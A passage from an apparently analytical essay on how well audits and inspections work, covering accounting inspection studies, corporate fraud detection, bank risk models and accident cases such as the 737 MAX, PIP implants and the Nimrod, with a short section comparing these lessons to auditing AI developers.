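A better test compares auditors who face inspection with auditors who don't, using measures that the inspectors do not produce. Foreign auditors allow this comparison because the PCAOB is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, wherever the auditor is based, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work. They were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

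Countries that keep inspectors out may differ from others in ways that also affect audits. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, partly address this problem by looking at changes after an auditor's first inspection. The clients they studied, in 55 countries, had no American listing, so the PCAOB had no authority over their audits. Audit quality improved for these clients too, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. This suggests that audit firms changed how they worked in general and didn't just tidy the files an inspector might open.

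In the United States, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) compared changes at audit firms that received better and worse inspection reports. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on clients' controls. A 2015 version of the paper reported that clients deserved these extra adverse opinions, so the auditors were not just being more cautious with everyone. Audit fees also rose.

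This result was not guaranteed, since an auditor who issues an adverse opinion is more likely to lose the client. DeFond and Lennox also cite research that found little evidence of American clients leaving an auditor after a bad inspection report. DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients keep it honest, but this requires those clients to care about its reputation. Andersen's clients did leave, but only after a national scandal. Auditors seem to lose few clients over ordinary poor work, which makes a public inspector more useful.

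Audit firms also inspect their own teams, with less lasting results. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that teams can often predict which audits their firm will inspect and put extra effort into those. After a good rating, their effort returns to its previous level, much as hospital death rates return to normal after the surveyors leave. Teams that receive a bad rating work harder on that client's later audits.

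Most of this evidence is about the quality of audits and accounts. It doesn't show how much money better audits saved investors, which would be the financial equivalent of counting injuries.

### Who finds fraud

Investors probably care most about whether audits prevent or expose large frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. Auditors did so in 10% of cases, compared with 17% for employees, 13% for the media, 13% for regulators of other industries and 7% for the SEC. They credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

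The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after Enron and the reforms that followed. Dyck and colleagues link this to an October 2002 auditing standard that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. But many other things changed at the same time, including how much auditors feared that their firms would collapse as Andersen had.

Incentives may explain why auditors exposed so few frauds. Auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than auditors who did not, and there was no significant evidence that they gained others. Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Yet employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in healthcare can often claim a share of the money the government recovers,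 and successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. Paying insiders to report fraud may therefore usefully supplement audits.

These percentages understate what auditors contribute. The sample leaves out frauds that auditors stopped before they became public and frauds that managers never attempted because they expected an audit. It also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

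To estimate how many frauds stay hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used Andersen's collapse. Its former clients suddenly had new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) were all looking for the next Enron. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could expose these frauds but could not have deterred them. They made two assumptions: Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. The share of frauds that normally come to light is then:

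share of other companies with an exposed fraud ÷ share of former Andersen clients with an exposed fraud

If frauds emerged at 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients, for example, the normal detection rate would be one in three. The paper's best estimate is close to that, at 33% (confidence interval 24% to 45%). That estimate implies that about 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year (interval 7% to 14%). "Fraud" here means alleged misrepresentation, since nearly all such cases settle before a verdict.

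If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the estimate of hidden fraud is too low. The other assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, is more worrying, because the method would exaggerate hidden fraud if it were false. Earlier research had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office than among its local rivals' clients. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with others on eight measures from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that they were worse, in Texas or nationally. Some of those measures count only frauds that were caught, so they could miss a difference if Andersen was bad at catching fraud. The others avoid this problem because they predict fraud from the accounts themselves.

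Together, the two studies suggest that auditors publicly expose few frauds. If a third of frauds come to light and auditors expose 10% of those, they expose about 3% of all frauds. With the later figure of 24%, they expose about 8%. These estimates are very rough because the studies define fraud differently and the detection rate may have changed since.

Even so, the reforms could easily be worth their cost. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud cost shareholders $254 billion in 2004, while complying with Sarbanes-Oxley cost companies about $19.9 billion a year. The Act would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies that commit fraud from 10% to 9%, but the researchers did not measure whether it had this effect.

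### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company whose accounts received clean opinions from EY for about a decade. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Wirecard claimed that much of its profit came from partner firms in Asia and that the proceeds were in bank accounts managed by trustees. The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and in 2019 it published allegations of fraud drawing on internal company documents. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning new bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against journalists at the newspaper.

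In June 2020, EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 financial statements because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in trustee accounts existed. Two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money said they had no such accounts and that the documents were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

Whether cash exists is one of the easier things for an auditor to check, since the auditor can ask the bank. The Financial Times reported that EY went several years without direct confirmation from a Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums, and relied instead on documents from the trustee and Wirecard. The case is therefore better evidence of a badly performed audit than of a limit on what audits can do, though one case can't show how common such failures are. A direct request to the banks eventually ended the fraud, years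 after journalists had raised the alarm.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank supervisors check that a bank's accounts are accurate and also decide how much capital it needs. Capital is the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, required a bank to have €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, regardless of how risky the company was. Banks could therefore earn more from the same capital by lending to riskier companies.

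Its successor, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this. It let a bank estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and then hold less capital against safer loans. Before a model could affect capital requirements, the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and supervisors had to examine it. The bank then had to validate the model every year. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) took this route. They were mostly large, and such banks often run more than 100 models.

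Approval took years, so a bank could have some loans under approved models and others still waiting. A company could also borrow from two banks and have only one of its loans under an approved model. Both banks would estimate the chance that the company would default, but a low estimate would reduce the capital requirement only for the loan under the approved model. Behn and colleagues compared such estimates and found that, for the same company in the same year, they were 22–29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement.

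The errors were largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest. On average, banks put these companies' chance of default at 0.06% a year, but 0.53% of them defaulted. Banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to this group, but would have needed €6.10 at the actual default rate. Across all loans under approved models, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

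Banks seem to have known about at least some of this risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated. Banks with little capital to spare also understated risk more. However, larger banks understated default risk less than smaller banks using the same approach, which would be surprising if sophisticated banks were simply the best at exploiting the rules.

Some of the bias could have arisen innocently, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. If five banks assess the same company and make honest errors, the most optimistic bank may offer the best terms and win the business. The loan register will then contain only the most optimistic estimate. Whatever the cause, the banks had less capital to absorb losses than regulators intended.

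### Why approving a company's own model can backfire

Supervisors approve a bank's risk model using evidence from before the model was used to set the bank's capital requirement. Once the model sets that requirement, the bank benefits from low risk estimates, and its staff have a reason to leave out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a borrower's managers. In Germany, risk estimates for existing loans did not fall when the loans moved to an approved model. Underestimation was concentrated in new loans, for which supervisors had no earlier estimate for comparison.

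Supervisors also have trouble detecting the bias because they examine models one at a time and defaults are rare. Suppose a portfolio contains 200 companies from the group that banks rated safest, and defaults are independent. At the actual default rate of 0.53%, there is about a 35% chance that none will default in a given year. A supervisor could easily see no defaults that year and conclude that the model was fine. Behn and colleagues could detect the pattern because they had data from all the banks, along with estimates of interest rates that supervisors did not see.

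The case for these models is reasonable. Flat requirements had encouraged banks to make risky loans, and after the reform the banks with approved models expanded their lending most to companies they rated as safer. A biased estimate can still rank borrowers in roughly the right order, so capital requirements may have followed differences in risk better than before, even though they were too low overall. Borrowers may also have benefited from the extra lending. Behn and colleagues did not weigh these benefits against the danger of weaker banks, so their results don't show that the reform was a mistake.

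Regulators have kept the models but limited how much banks can benefit from them. The later Basel III rules set a minimum for the default probability a bank may use, and limit how far its total capital requirement can fall below the standard one. These floors are crude, but they work even if the supervisor never discovers that a model is biased. The European Central Bank also began a review of the models in 2017, with more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. Having supervisors write the models might reduce the bias, but Behn and colleagues doubt it would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those models too.

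### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers resemble audited companies and banks in some ways. A developer knows much more about its models than any outsider, and if it pays its own auditor, the auditor has the same reasons to be lenient as in finance. The German banks are a particularly close parallel. If a regulator let a developer's own tests determine which safeguards its model needed, the developer would save money whenever the tests made the model look less dangerous, even if the regulator had approved the tests in advance.

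Financial auditors have an advantage over AI auditors because accounting standards, developed over many decades, specify in detail what counts as revenue or a debt. There is no comparable agreement on how to measure whether an AI model is safe enough, so two competent auditors could examine the same model and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule.

An auditor can also check a company's accounts against outside records, because its cash should appear in its bank's records and its sales in its customers' records. EY eventually tried to do this with Wirecard's missing money. An AI auditor can compare a developer's safety report with its test logs, but no outside party has a record of what the model would do in a situation nobody has tried. Loans also default often enough for researchers to discover, within a few years, that the banks' estimates were too low. If an AI developer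 underestimated the chance of a rare catastrophe by a factor of ten, there might be no failures that reveal the error before the catastrophe happens.

An AI regulator could still copy the parts of financial regulation that don't depend on a ledger. It could inspect auditors' files and publish what it finds, or reward employees who report serious violations. It could also set minimum safeguards that a developer must keep however good its own test results look, as Basel III does for capital.

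## Accidents and scandals that followed passed audits

EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade before the company collapsed, and many other scandals and disasters have followed passed checks. Investigators in official inquiries can demand documents, question staff and examine wreckage, so they can often establish how a particular check failed in far more detail than a trial or a table of accident rates can. But inquiries can't establish how often checks fail, because no inquiry is held when an audit prevents a disaster.

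Suppose a country has 10,000 food plants, each of which must pass an audit to operate. A hundred of them are dangerous, and half of those would cause an outbreak unless someone fixed them. If auditors find and fix 90 of the dangerous plants and wrongly pass the other ten, there will be about five outbreaks. If they miss all 100, there will be 50. Someone who read only the inquiries into these outbreaks would learn in both cases that every plant involved had passed its audit, although audits prevented 90% of the outbreaks in the first case and none in the second.

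Nine private food audit firms say they carry out more than 200,000 audits and inspections a year, according to a column by the Canadian food lawyer Ronald Doering. He also describes a paper by Douglas Powell and colleagues, *Audits and Inspections Are Never Enough*, which documents several major outbreaks at food processors that had passed third-party audits. A few outbreaks among so many audits could occur whether the audits work well or do almost nothing.

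National death rates are not much better as evidence. *Twice as likely to die* (Wassenaar, 2024) suggests that safety auditing may have failed in New Zealand, where a 2015 law made company directors responsible for verifying that their firms manage safety. New Zealanders are still about twice as likely as Australians to die at work. But the article's figures show that New Zealand's rate fell from 23.9 deaths per million people of working age in 2016 to 17.8 in 2022, while Australia's hardly changed. Neither comparison reveals much about audits, because the two countries have different industries and the law does not specify how directors should do the verification.

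### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs but delegates much of the checking to people who represent the agency while the manufacturer employs and pays them. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), a Lion Air MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019, killing all 157.

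In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, raising the limit on each movement of the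 tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers assessing the aircraft never learned about the change.

FAA specialists objected to parts of the design. According to the investigators, FAA managers undercut those specialists and sided with Boeing, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the findings and relied partly on whistleblowers, but they also had Boeing's internal records. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations. If they were right, an aircraft could comply and still have a fault that killed 346 people.

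After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency sent pilots a warning but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Four missing bolts

Boeing's next crisis began in its factory. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use as an emergency exit. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents.

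Four bolts that should have held the door plug in place were missing. Boeing's workers had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it, then closed it without putting the bolts back. Only certain technicians were supposed to open or close door plugs, and none of them was working when somebody closed this one. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains that nobody documented the job, so no quality inspector came to check it. The inspection step was sensible, but it depended on a record of the work, so it failed when workers ignored the procedure.

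The investigators put most of the blame on Boeing's training, guidance and supervision. They also blamed the FAA because its surveillance and audit planning had failed to identify and resolve Boeing's recurring problems with records and manufacturing faults, according to FLYING's *NTSB Determines Probable Cause of Door Plug Accident*. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, told a public meeting that the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

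The FAA found plenty of faults once it looked harder. In a six-week audit after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks on its production of the MAX, according to The New York Times. (Auditors who arrive after an accident have a better idea of where to look, so this doesn't prove that they would have found the same faults a year earlier.)

FLYING's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* reports that the NTSB recommended stronger FAA surveillance and also wanted Boeing to redesign the door plug for new aircraft and retrofit existing ones. A suitable redesign could protect passengers even when nobody completes the paperwork that triggers an inspection.

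### Implants filled with industrial silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) supplied breast implants to some 300,000 women around the world. Under European law, manufacturers of such implants hired a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a government, and did not need a government agency's approval before sale. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system and later its design file. The file specified a medical-grade silicone gel.

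For most of a decade, PIP filled the majority of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. TÜV visited the company eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested, according to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier. In 2013, a French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

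Inspectors from the French medical safety agency discovered the gel in March 2010, when they visited the factory after an increase in reported ruptures. A British government review led by Bruce Keogh later estimated that PIP's implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands, although it found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

PIP's fraud was deliberate, but the company would have struggled to make its purchases match its sales. A company that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 millilitres of gel in each needs 30,000 litres. Invoices for much less of the approved gel would have exposed the fraud, much as a direct request to the banks eventually exposed Wirecard. TÜV instead reviewed PIP's description of how it made its implants, which a dishonest company can falsify.

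The European Court of Justice held that the law did not generally oblige certifiers to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. They had to take further steps only when they had evidence that a product might not comply. A certifier could therefore meet the usual requirements without learning what was inside the implants. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had been negligent, and in 2021 an appeal court decided that it had. The European Union now requires certifiers of such devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

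### A certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, a private standard that covers child labour, pay, working hours and trade unions as well as health and safety. RINA had left the inspection to a Pakistani subcontractor.

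Survivors and investigators described locked exits, barred windows and an extra wooden floor inside the building. These hazards were obvious, and a standard that requires safe exits covers them. Early inquiries suspected an electrical fault, but in 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire, which prosecutors linked to extortion. The arson explains how the fire began, but not why so many people couldn't get out.

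It is less clear what the auditors could have seen. RINA has denied responsibility for the deaths. Managers may have unlocked exits for a visit and locked them again afterwards, in which case an accurate report could have been out of date within hours. The New York Times reported that managers knew about inspections in advance and coached workers on what to say. But managers could not have removed the bars from every window for each audit, and an auditor who walked the escape routes should have noticed the extra floor. The explanation is probably a mixture of a staged visit and a poor inspection.

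The certificate could also have discouraged others from making their own checks. A foreign buyer without staff in Karachi had little other information, and one who trusts a certificate has less reason to send an engineer. If it did, a false pass can be worse than no audit, though the inquiries did not establish what buyers would have done without the certificate.

### Peanuts with a "superior" rating

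In March 2008, a private audit firm gave the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, the "superior" rating that McAllister criticised. The company paid for the audit, and the food manufacturer Kellogg, one of its customers, relied on the result. The company was the source of a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009. American health officials counted 714 illnesses in 46 states and linked nine deaths to the outbreak.

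FDA inspectors later found that the company's own tests had detected salmonella 12 times in 2007 and 2008, and that it had shipped the products anyway, usually after another test came back clean. Retesting until a sample passes is dangerous because salmonella is often spread unevenly through a batch. If a test detects salmonella in only 30% of samples from a contaminated batch, a retest will come back clean 70% of the time. The company also sent customers false test certificates, and a court sentenced its chief executive to 28 years in prison in 2015.

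The company's dishonesty doesn't fully explain why it passed the audit, because other auditors reached a different verdict. Documents that a congressional committee released in 2009 show that Nestlé sent its own staff to the Georgia plant in 2002 and to another of the company's plants, in Texas, in 2006, and rejected both as suppliers. The auditor who later awarded the "superior" rating specialised in fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts readily carry salmonella, according to The New York Times. He also wasn't required to test for it.

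In 2011, listeria in melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado killed 33 people. Days before officials identified the outbreak, an auditor had scored the farm's packing operation at 96%, which counted as "superior". The FDA considered the audit seriously deficient, while the audit firm said its auditor had worked with great care. They could disagree because the standard left out so much. According to the consultant Roy Costa in Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third-Party Food Safety Audits*, the standard did not require a disinfectant in the water that washed the melons, and it treated equipment tests as optional.

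Costa, who has worked in food safety for almost 40 years, describes private auditors as having little power. They usually announced their visits, sometimes months ahead, and could not take their own samples. A plant that failed to validate the cleanliness of its recirculated washing water might lose ten points out of more than 1,000. Auditors who saw contaminated food could not stop production, and a confidentiality clause usually prevented them from telling the authorities. Buyers could cancel their orders, but they needed the product and rarely did.

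The scoring problem would remain even with honest auditors. If a plant loses 1% of its marks for a fault that could kill people, it can still score 99%. A pass mark for each critical hazard would prevent a plant from making up for dirty water with good records elsewhere.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review published by the British government in 2009, concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air pipe in a compartment on the aircraft's underside.

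The danger had built up over decades. The original design put a hot pipe where leaking fuel could reach it. Engineers later added a cooling system that kept hot air in the pipework for much more of each flight, and then in-flight refuelling equipment, which made a fuel overflow more likely. Each change could look acceptable on its own, but together they brought fuel and an ignition source into the same compartment.

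A safety case should have revealed this. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, drew one up with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. QinetiQ supported the result without properly reading BAE's reports.

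A clean record over long service, like the Nimrod's, is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a fleet has flown for 30 years without a particular kind of fire, the rule of three implies that such fires could still occur as often as once every ten years, assuming the aircraft and its use have not changed. The Nimrod had changed a great deal. A hot air duct also burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, but nobody took this warning as a reason to reopen the whole safety case.

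Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and saved XV230. Leveson worries that people who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is, and this seems to fit what happened here. But an independent reviewer also formally approved the safety case, and that approval was useless because the reviewer did not seriously try to find mistakes.

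### What inquiries blame

Single cases may be unrepresentative, so it helps to compare many of them. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, studied 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for places where investigators described what an audit could have done differently, and identified nine kinds of failure in four groups:

- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
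- Audits failed to prompt timely action on known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of an audit.
- Audits neglected critical hazards, either by concentrating on paperwork or by missing threats while praising the organisation's performance.

The last of these failures, which the researchers call "failing silently", may be the most harmful. A manager who knows that nobody has checked a system might stay cautious, but one whose system has been praised has a reason to relax. *Issues in the Assurance and Verification of Work Health and Safety Information* (Martinov-Bennie, O'Neill and colleagues, 2014), an Australian literature review, similarly warns that a poor safety management system can hide hazards, as one did before an explosion at an Esso plant in Victoria. It adds that an ineffective audit may harm safety as well as waste time.

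The study of accident reports relies on investigators' statements about what an audit could have achieved. These are judgments about events that never happened, made after the cause of the accident was known. A threat that looks obvious in a final report may have been one of 200 items on an auditor's list. The study is therefore better evidence of what investigators expect from audits than of what better audits would have prevented.

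The 44 reports also can't show what share of accidents involved a failed audit. In an interview with Kell, *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, Hutchinson said he had searched thousands of investigations and found that very few discussed audits. He could not tell whether audits had played no part in the other cases or whether investigators hadn't thought to ask about them.

### What auditors ask companies to fix

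In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae also studied audits without starting from an accident. They analysed one large organisation's internal audit reports, including the corrective actions that auditors requested, and concluded that audits can provide comfort instead of fixing serious safety problems.

Hutchinson told Kell that the recommendations were often superficial and that even audits of the most important safety controls almost never dealt directly with a source of harm. An audit meant to prevent vehicles from crushing people, for example, would check that a vehicle management plan existed and that someone had signed it recently, but not how people and vehicles moved around the site. An audit about falls would examine permits for working at height.

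Suppose a site has an unprotected edge and an out-of-date permit form. An auditor who examines only documents will find the form, and the company will correct it. The report will show that the company fixed every problem the auditor found, but workers will still be able to fall off the edge. A regulator who measures success by the share of findings that companies close would not notice that the hazard remains.

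Many audits also serve purposes other than finding hazards. On a construction project, a contractor may have to send the client an emergency plan before work can start. Writing the plan might improve the emergency response, but work can start whether or not it does. Hutchinson calls such documents "enabling devices" because they let work go ahead. Similarly, New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010, had a ventilation plan that appeared to follow good international practice but could not control the gas.

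*Audit masquerade* covers a single organisation, so others may do better. Some auditors told Hutchinson that their job was to check documents and that inspections should cover the rest. That division is reasonable if somebody does the inspections and senior managers know what the audit left out. Hutchinson suggests that companies ask their boards what they think an audit does. He has become more sympathetic to auditors, who complained to him about having only two days on a site and about companies that put on a show for them. He thinks audits are probably beneficial overall, though not always in the way people expect.

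Drawing on *Audit masquerade*, Wassenaar advises auditors to watch people work and talk to groups of workers, so they can compare what people do with what the procedures describe. Wassenaar also advises companies to require corrections where the two differ, and suggests that a series of audits on specific themes may uncover more than a single broad one.

### Advice for offshore oil

The Deepwater Horizon disaster led American regulators to require offshore oil companies to have safety and environmental management systems. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, examined how to judge whether these systems worked. Its report, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems*, recommended judging the attitudes and actions of the people doing the work more than their documents.

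The committee warned that penalising companies for missing paperwork would encourage them to focus on paperwork. It considered audits insufficient by themselves and wanted the regulator to combine them with inspections, performance indicators and a whistleblower programme. An audit would help only if the company used the results to detect trends, correct faults and record what it had done.

Inspectors need time to observe attitudes on a platform, and the American regulator's stricter independence rules left them with less of it. Its inspectors generally could not fly in an oil company's helicopters, eat its food or stay overnight on its platforms, because the regulator wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. They therefore spent much of their time travelling. Every other offshore regulator the committee consulted allowed these things, and California's said that conversations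 with crew on the way to a platform were extremely useful for learning what was really going on. The committee asked the American regulator to reconsider.

More controversially, the committee thought that a truly independent audit by a company's own staff could be more effective than a third-party audit, because insiders know the operation better and managers may take more responsibility for problems that their own colleagues find. The committee had no controlled comparison and relied mainly on its members' experience and on presentations, including one from an industry representative whose company already preferred internal audits.

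Evidence from other cases partly supports the committee. Palmarozzo found that a retailer's own staff recorded more violations at its suppliers than outside auditors did, and Nestlé's staff were much stricter with the Peanut Corporation than the auditor that company had hired. But in both cases the stricter auditors worked for a customer, not the audited company. PIP's internal auditors were unlikely to expose their own chief executive. Internal audits seem most useful when a company wants to know about its problems, and a regulator can't safely assume that every company does.

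### Risks that audits tend to miss

The cases suggest six kinds of risk that deserve particular attention from anyone designing an audit. They call for different remedies.

| Risk | Example | What might have caught or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed conduct | PIP hid its industrial silicone | Surprise visits, product tests and supplier records |
| Hazard outside the standard | The peanut auditor did not have to test for salmonella | A standard based on the hazards of each product |
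| Interaction between parts | Fuel reached a hot pipe on the Nimrod | Analysis of the whole aircraft after each modification |
| Change after the check | Boeing strengthened MCAS during certification | A new assessment after any important change |
| Weak follow-up | The FAA did not resolve Boeing's recurring record-keeping faults | Penalties that rise when a fault recurs |
| Rare catastrophic failure | Decades of Nimrod flights revealed little about the fire risk | A design in which one leak cannot cause a fire |

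Concealment and weak follow-up are mostly problems of effort and incentives, so regulators could reduce them with more intrusive audits and firmer penalties. Changes made after an audit are harder to deal with, because frequent reassessment is expensive and the company decides which changes count as important. Rare failures and interactions between parts are the hardest, because even a diligent auditor may have no failure to observe, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly (a system with 10 parts has 45 pairs, and one with 100 has 4,950).

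Five cases are too few to show which of these risks is the most common. Inquiries also focus on disasters, so the list probably overrepresents disasters and underrepresents the ordinary injuries that OSHA's inspectors reduce.

### Were these just bad audits?

Defenders of auditing can reply that several of these audits were badly run, and the facts largely support them. Nestlé's staff rejected the Peanut Corporation, French inspectors discovered PIP's gel on a visit, and Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have saved the Nimrod. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to call them "risk cases" so that people would use them to look for danger. Caixin's *For Worker Safety, Phony Risk Assessments Are a Hazard in Themselves* (2021) reports that the agency that assessed a chemical company before an explosion in Xiangshui, China, was accused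 of a serious discrepancy between its report and the actual conditions. If the report was false, the case is hardly evidence about what an honest assessment could achieve.

But a regulator has to consider the audits that its rules will produce. The Peanut Corporation and PIP paid their auditors, PIP knew when to expect them, and Boeing paid the employees who represented the FAA. The Gujarat trial showed that auditors often misreport under such arrangements. If bad audits are a predictable result of the rules, the rules are at fault as well as the auditors. The trial also gives some reason for optimism, since it showed that governments can make auditors more honest by changing the rules.

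The reply is weakest for the 737 MAX. More honest disclosure would have helped, and a stricter FAA might have questioned the assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. But Boeing and the FAA both believed that the aircraft complied, so more careful checking against the same standard might have produced the same certificate. The lasting fix included a change to the MCAS software. When the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, MCAS compared the readings from both sensors and could activate only once per event, so a single bad sensor could no longer make it push the nose down repeatedly.

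## Studies comparing built-in safety with later checks

The 737 MAX returned to service after both a software change and a new FAA review, so no one can tell from this case how much safety each step added. For cars and phone software, researchers have measured built-in safety and later checks separately, so the two can only be compared indirectly. For AI models, they have made more direct comparisons by training similar models and adding safety measures early in some and late in others.

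### Annual car inspections

A periodic car inspection is a simple audit in which a mechanic checks the brakes, tyres, lights and steering against a standard, and the owner has to repair whatever fails. From 1986 to 1990, researchers in Norway randomly assigned about 204,000 cars to three groups to test whether inspections prevent accidents. Inspectors examined 46,000 cars every year for three years, another 46,000 once, and the other 112,000 not at all. Stein Fosser reported in 1992 that the inspected cars were in better technical condition, but that accident rates over four years did not differ between the groups.

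The trial could detect differences of more than about 3%, according to wheelchair.ch's *L'efficacité du contrôle périodique des véhicules*, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, cites estimates that component failure is a factor in only about 2 to 7% of American crashes. If the figure was 5% in Norway and inspections prevented 40% of those crashes, total crashes would fall by 2%, which the trial would probably have missed. Norwegian officials also stopped cars for roadside inspections, so owners in all three groups had some reason to maintain their cars. The trial therefore measured what periodic inspections add to roadside ones.

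Norway introduced an extensive car inspection programme after 1995, and a later evaluation matched inspection records with an insurance company's accident data. Cars with more defects had more accidents before inspection, and inspections led to many of the defects being repaired, yet the evaluation found no effect on accidents. One possible explanation is that people who neglect their cars also drive less carefully, so repairs would leave most of the risk in place. Inspections may be more effective for heavy vehicles. A separate Norwegian analysis estimated that abolishing their inspections would increase the number of trucks and buses in injury accidents by 5–10%, but the result was not statistically significant.

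American vehicle inspections find faults. In Pennsylvania in 2014, more than 529,000 vehicles, about 20% of those in the state, failed and then had repairs to pass. It is harder to tell whether this saves lives. *It's No Accident* (Hoagland and Woolley, 2018) compares New Jersey, which stopped requiring safety inspections in 2010, with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it beforehand. It finds no significant increase in accidents due to car failure.

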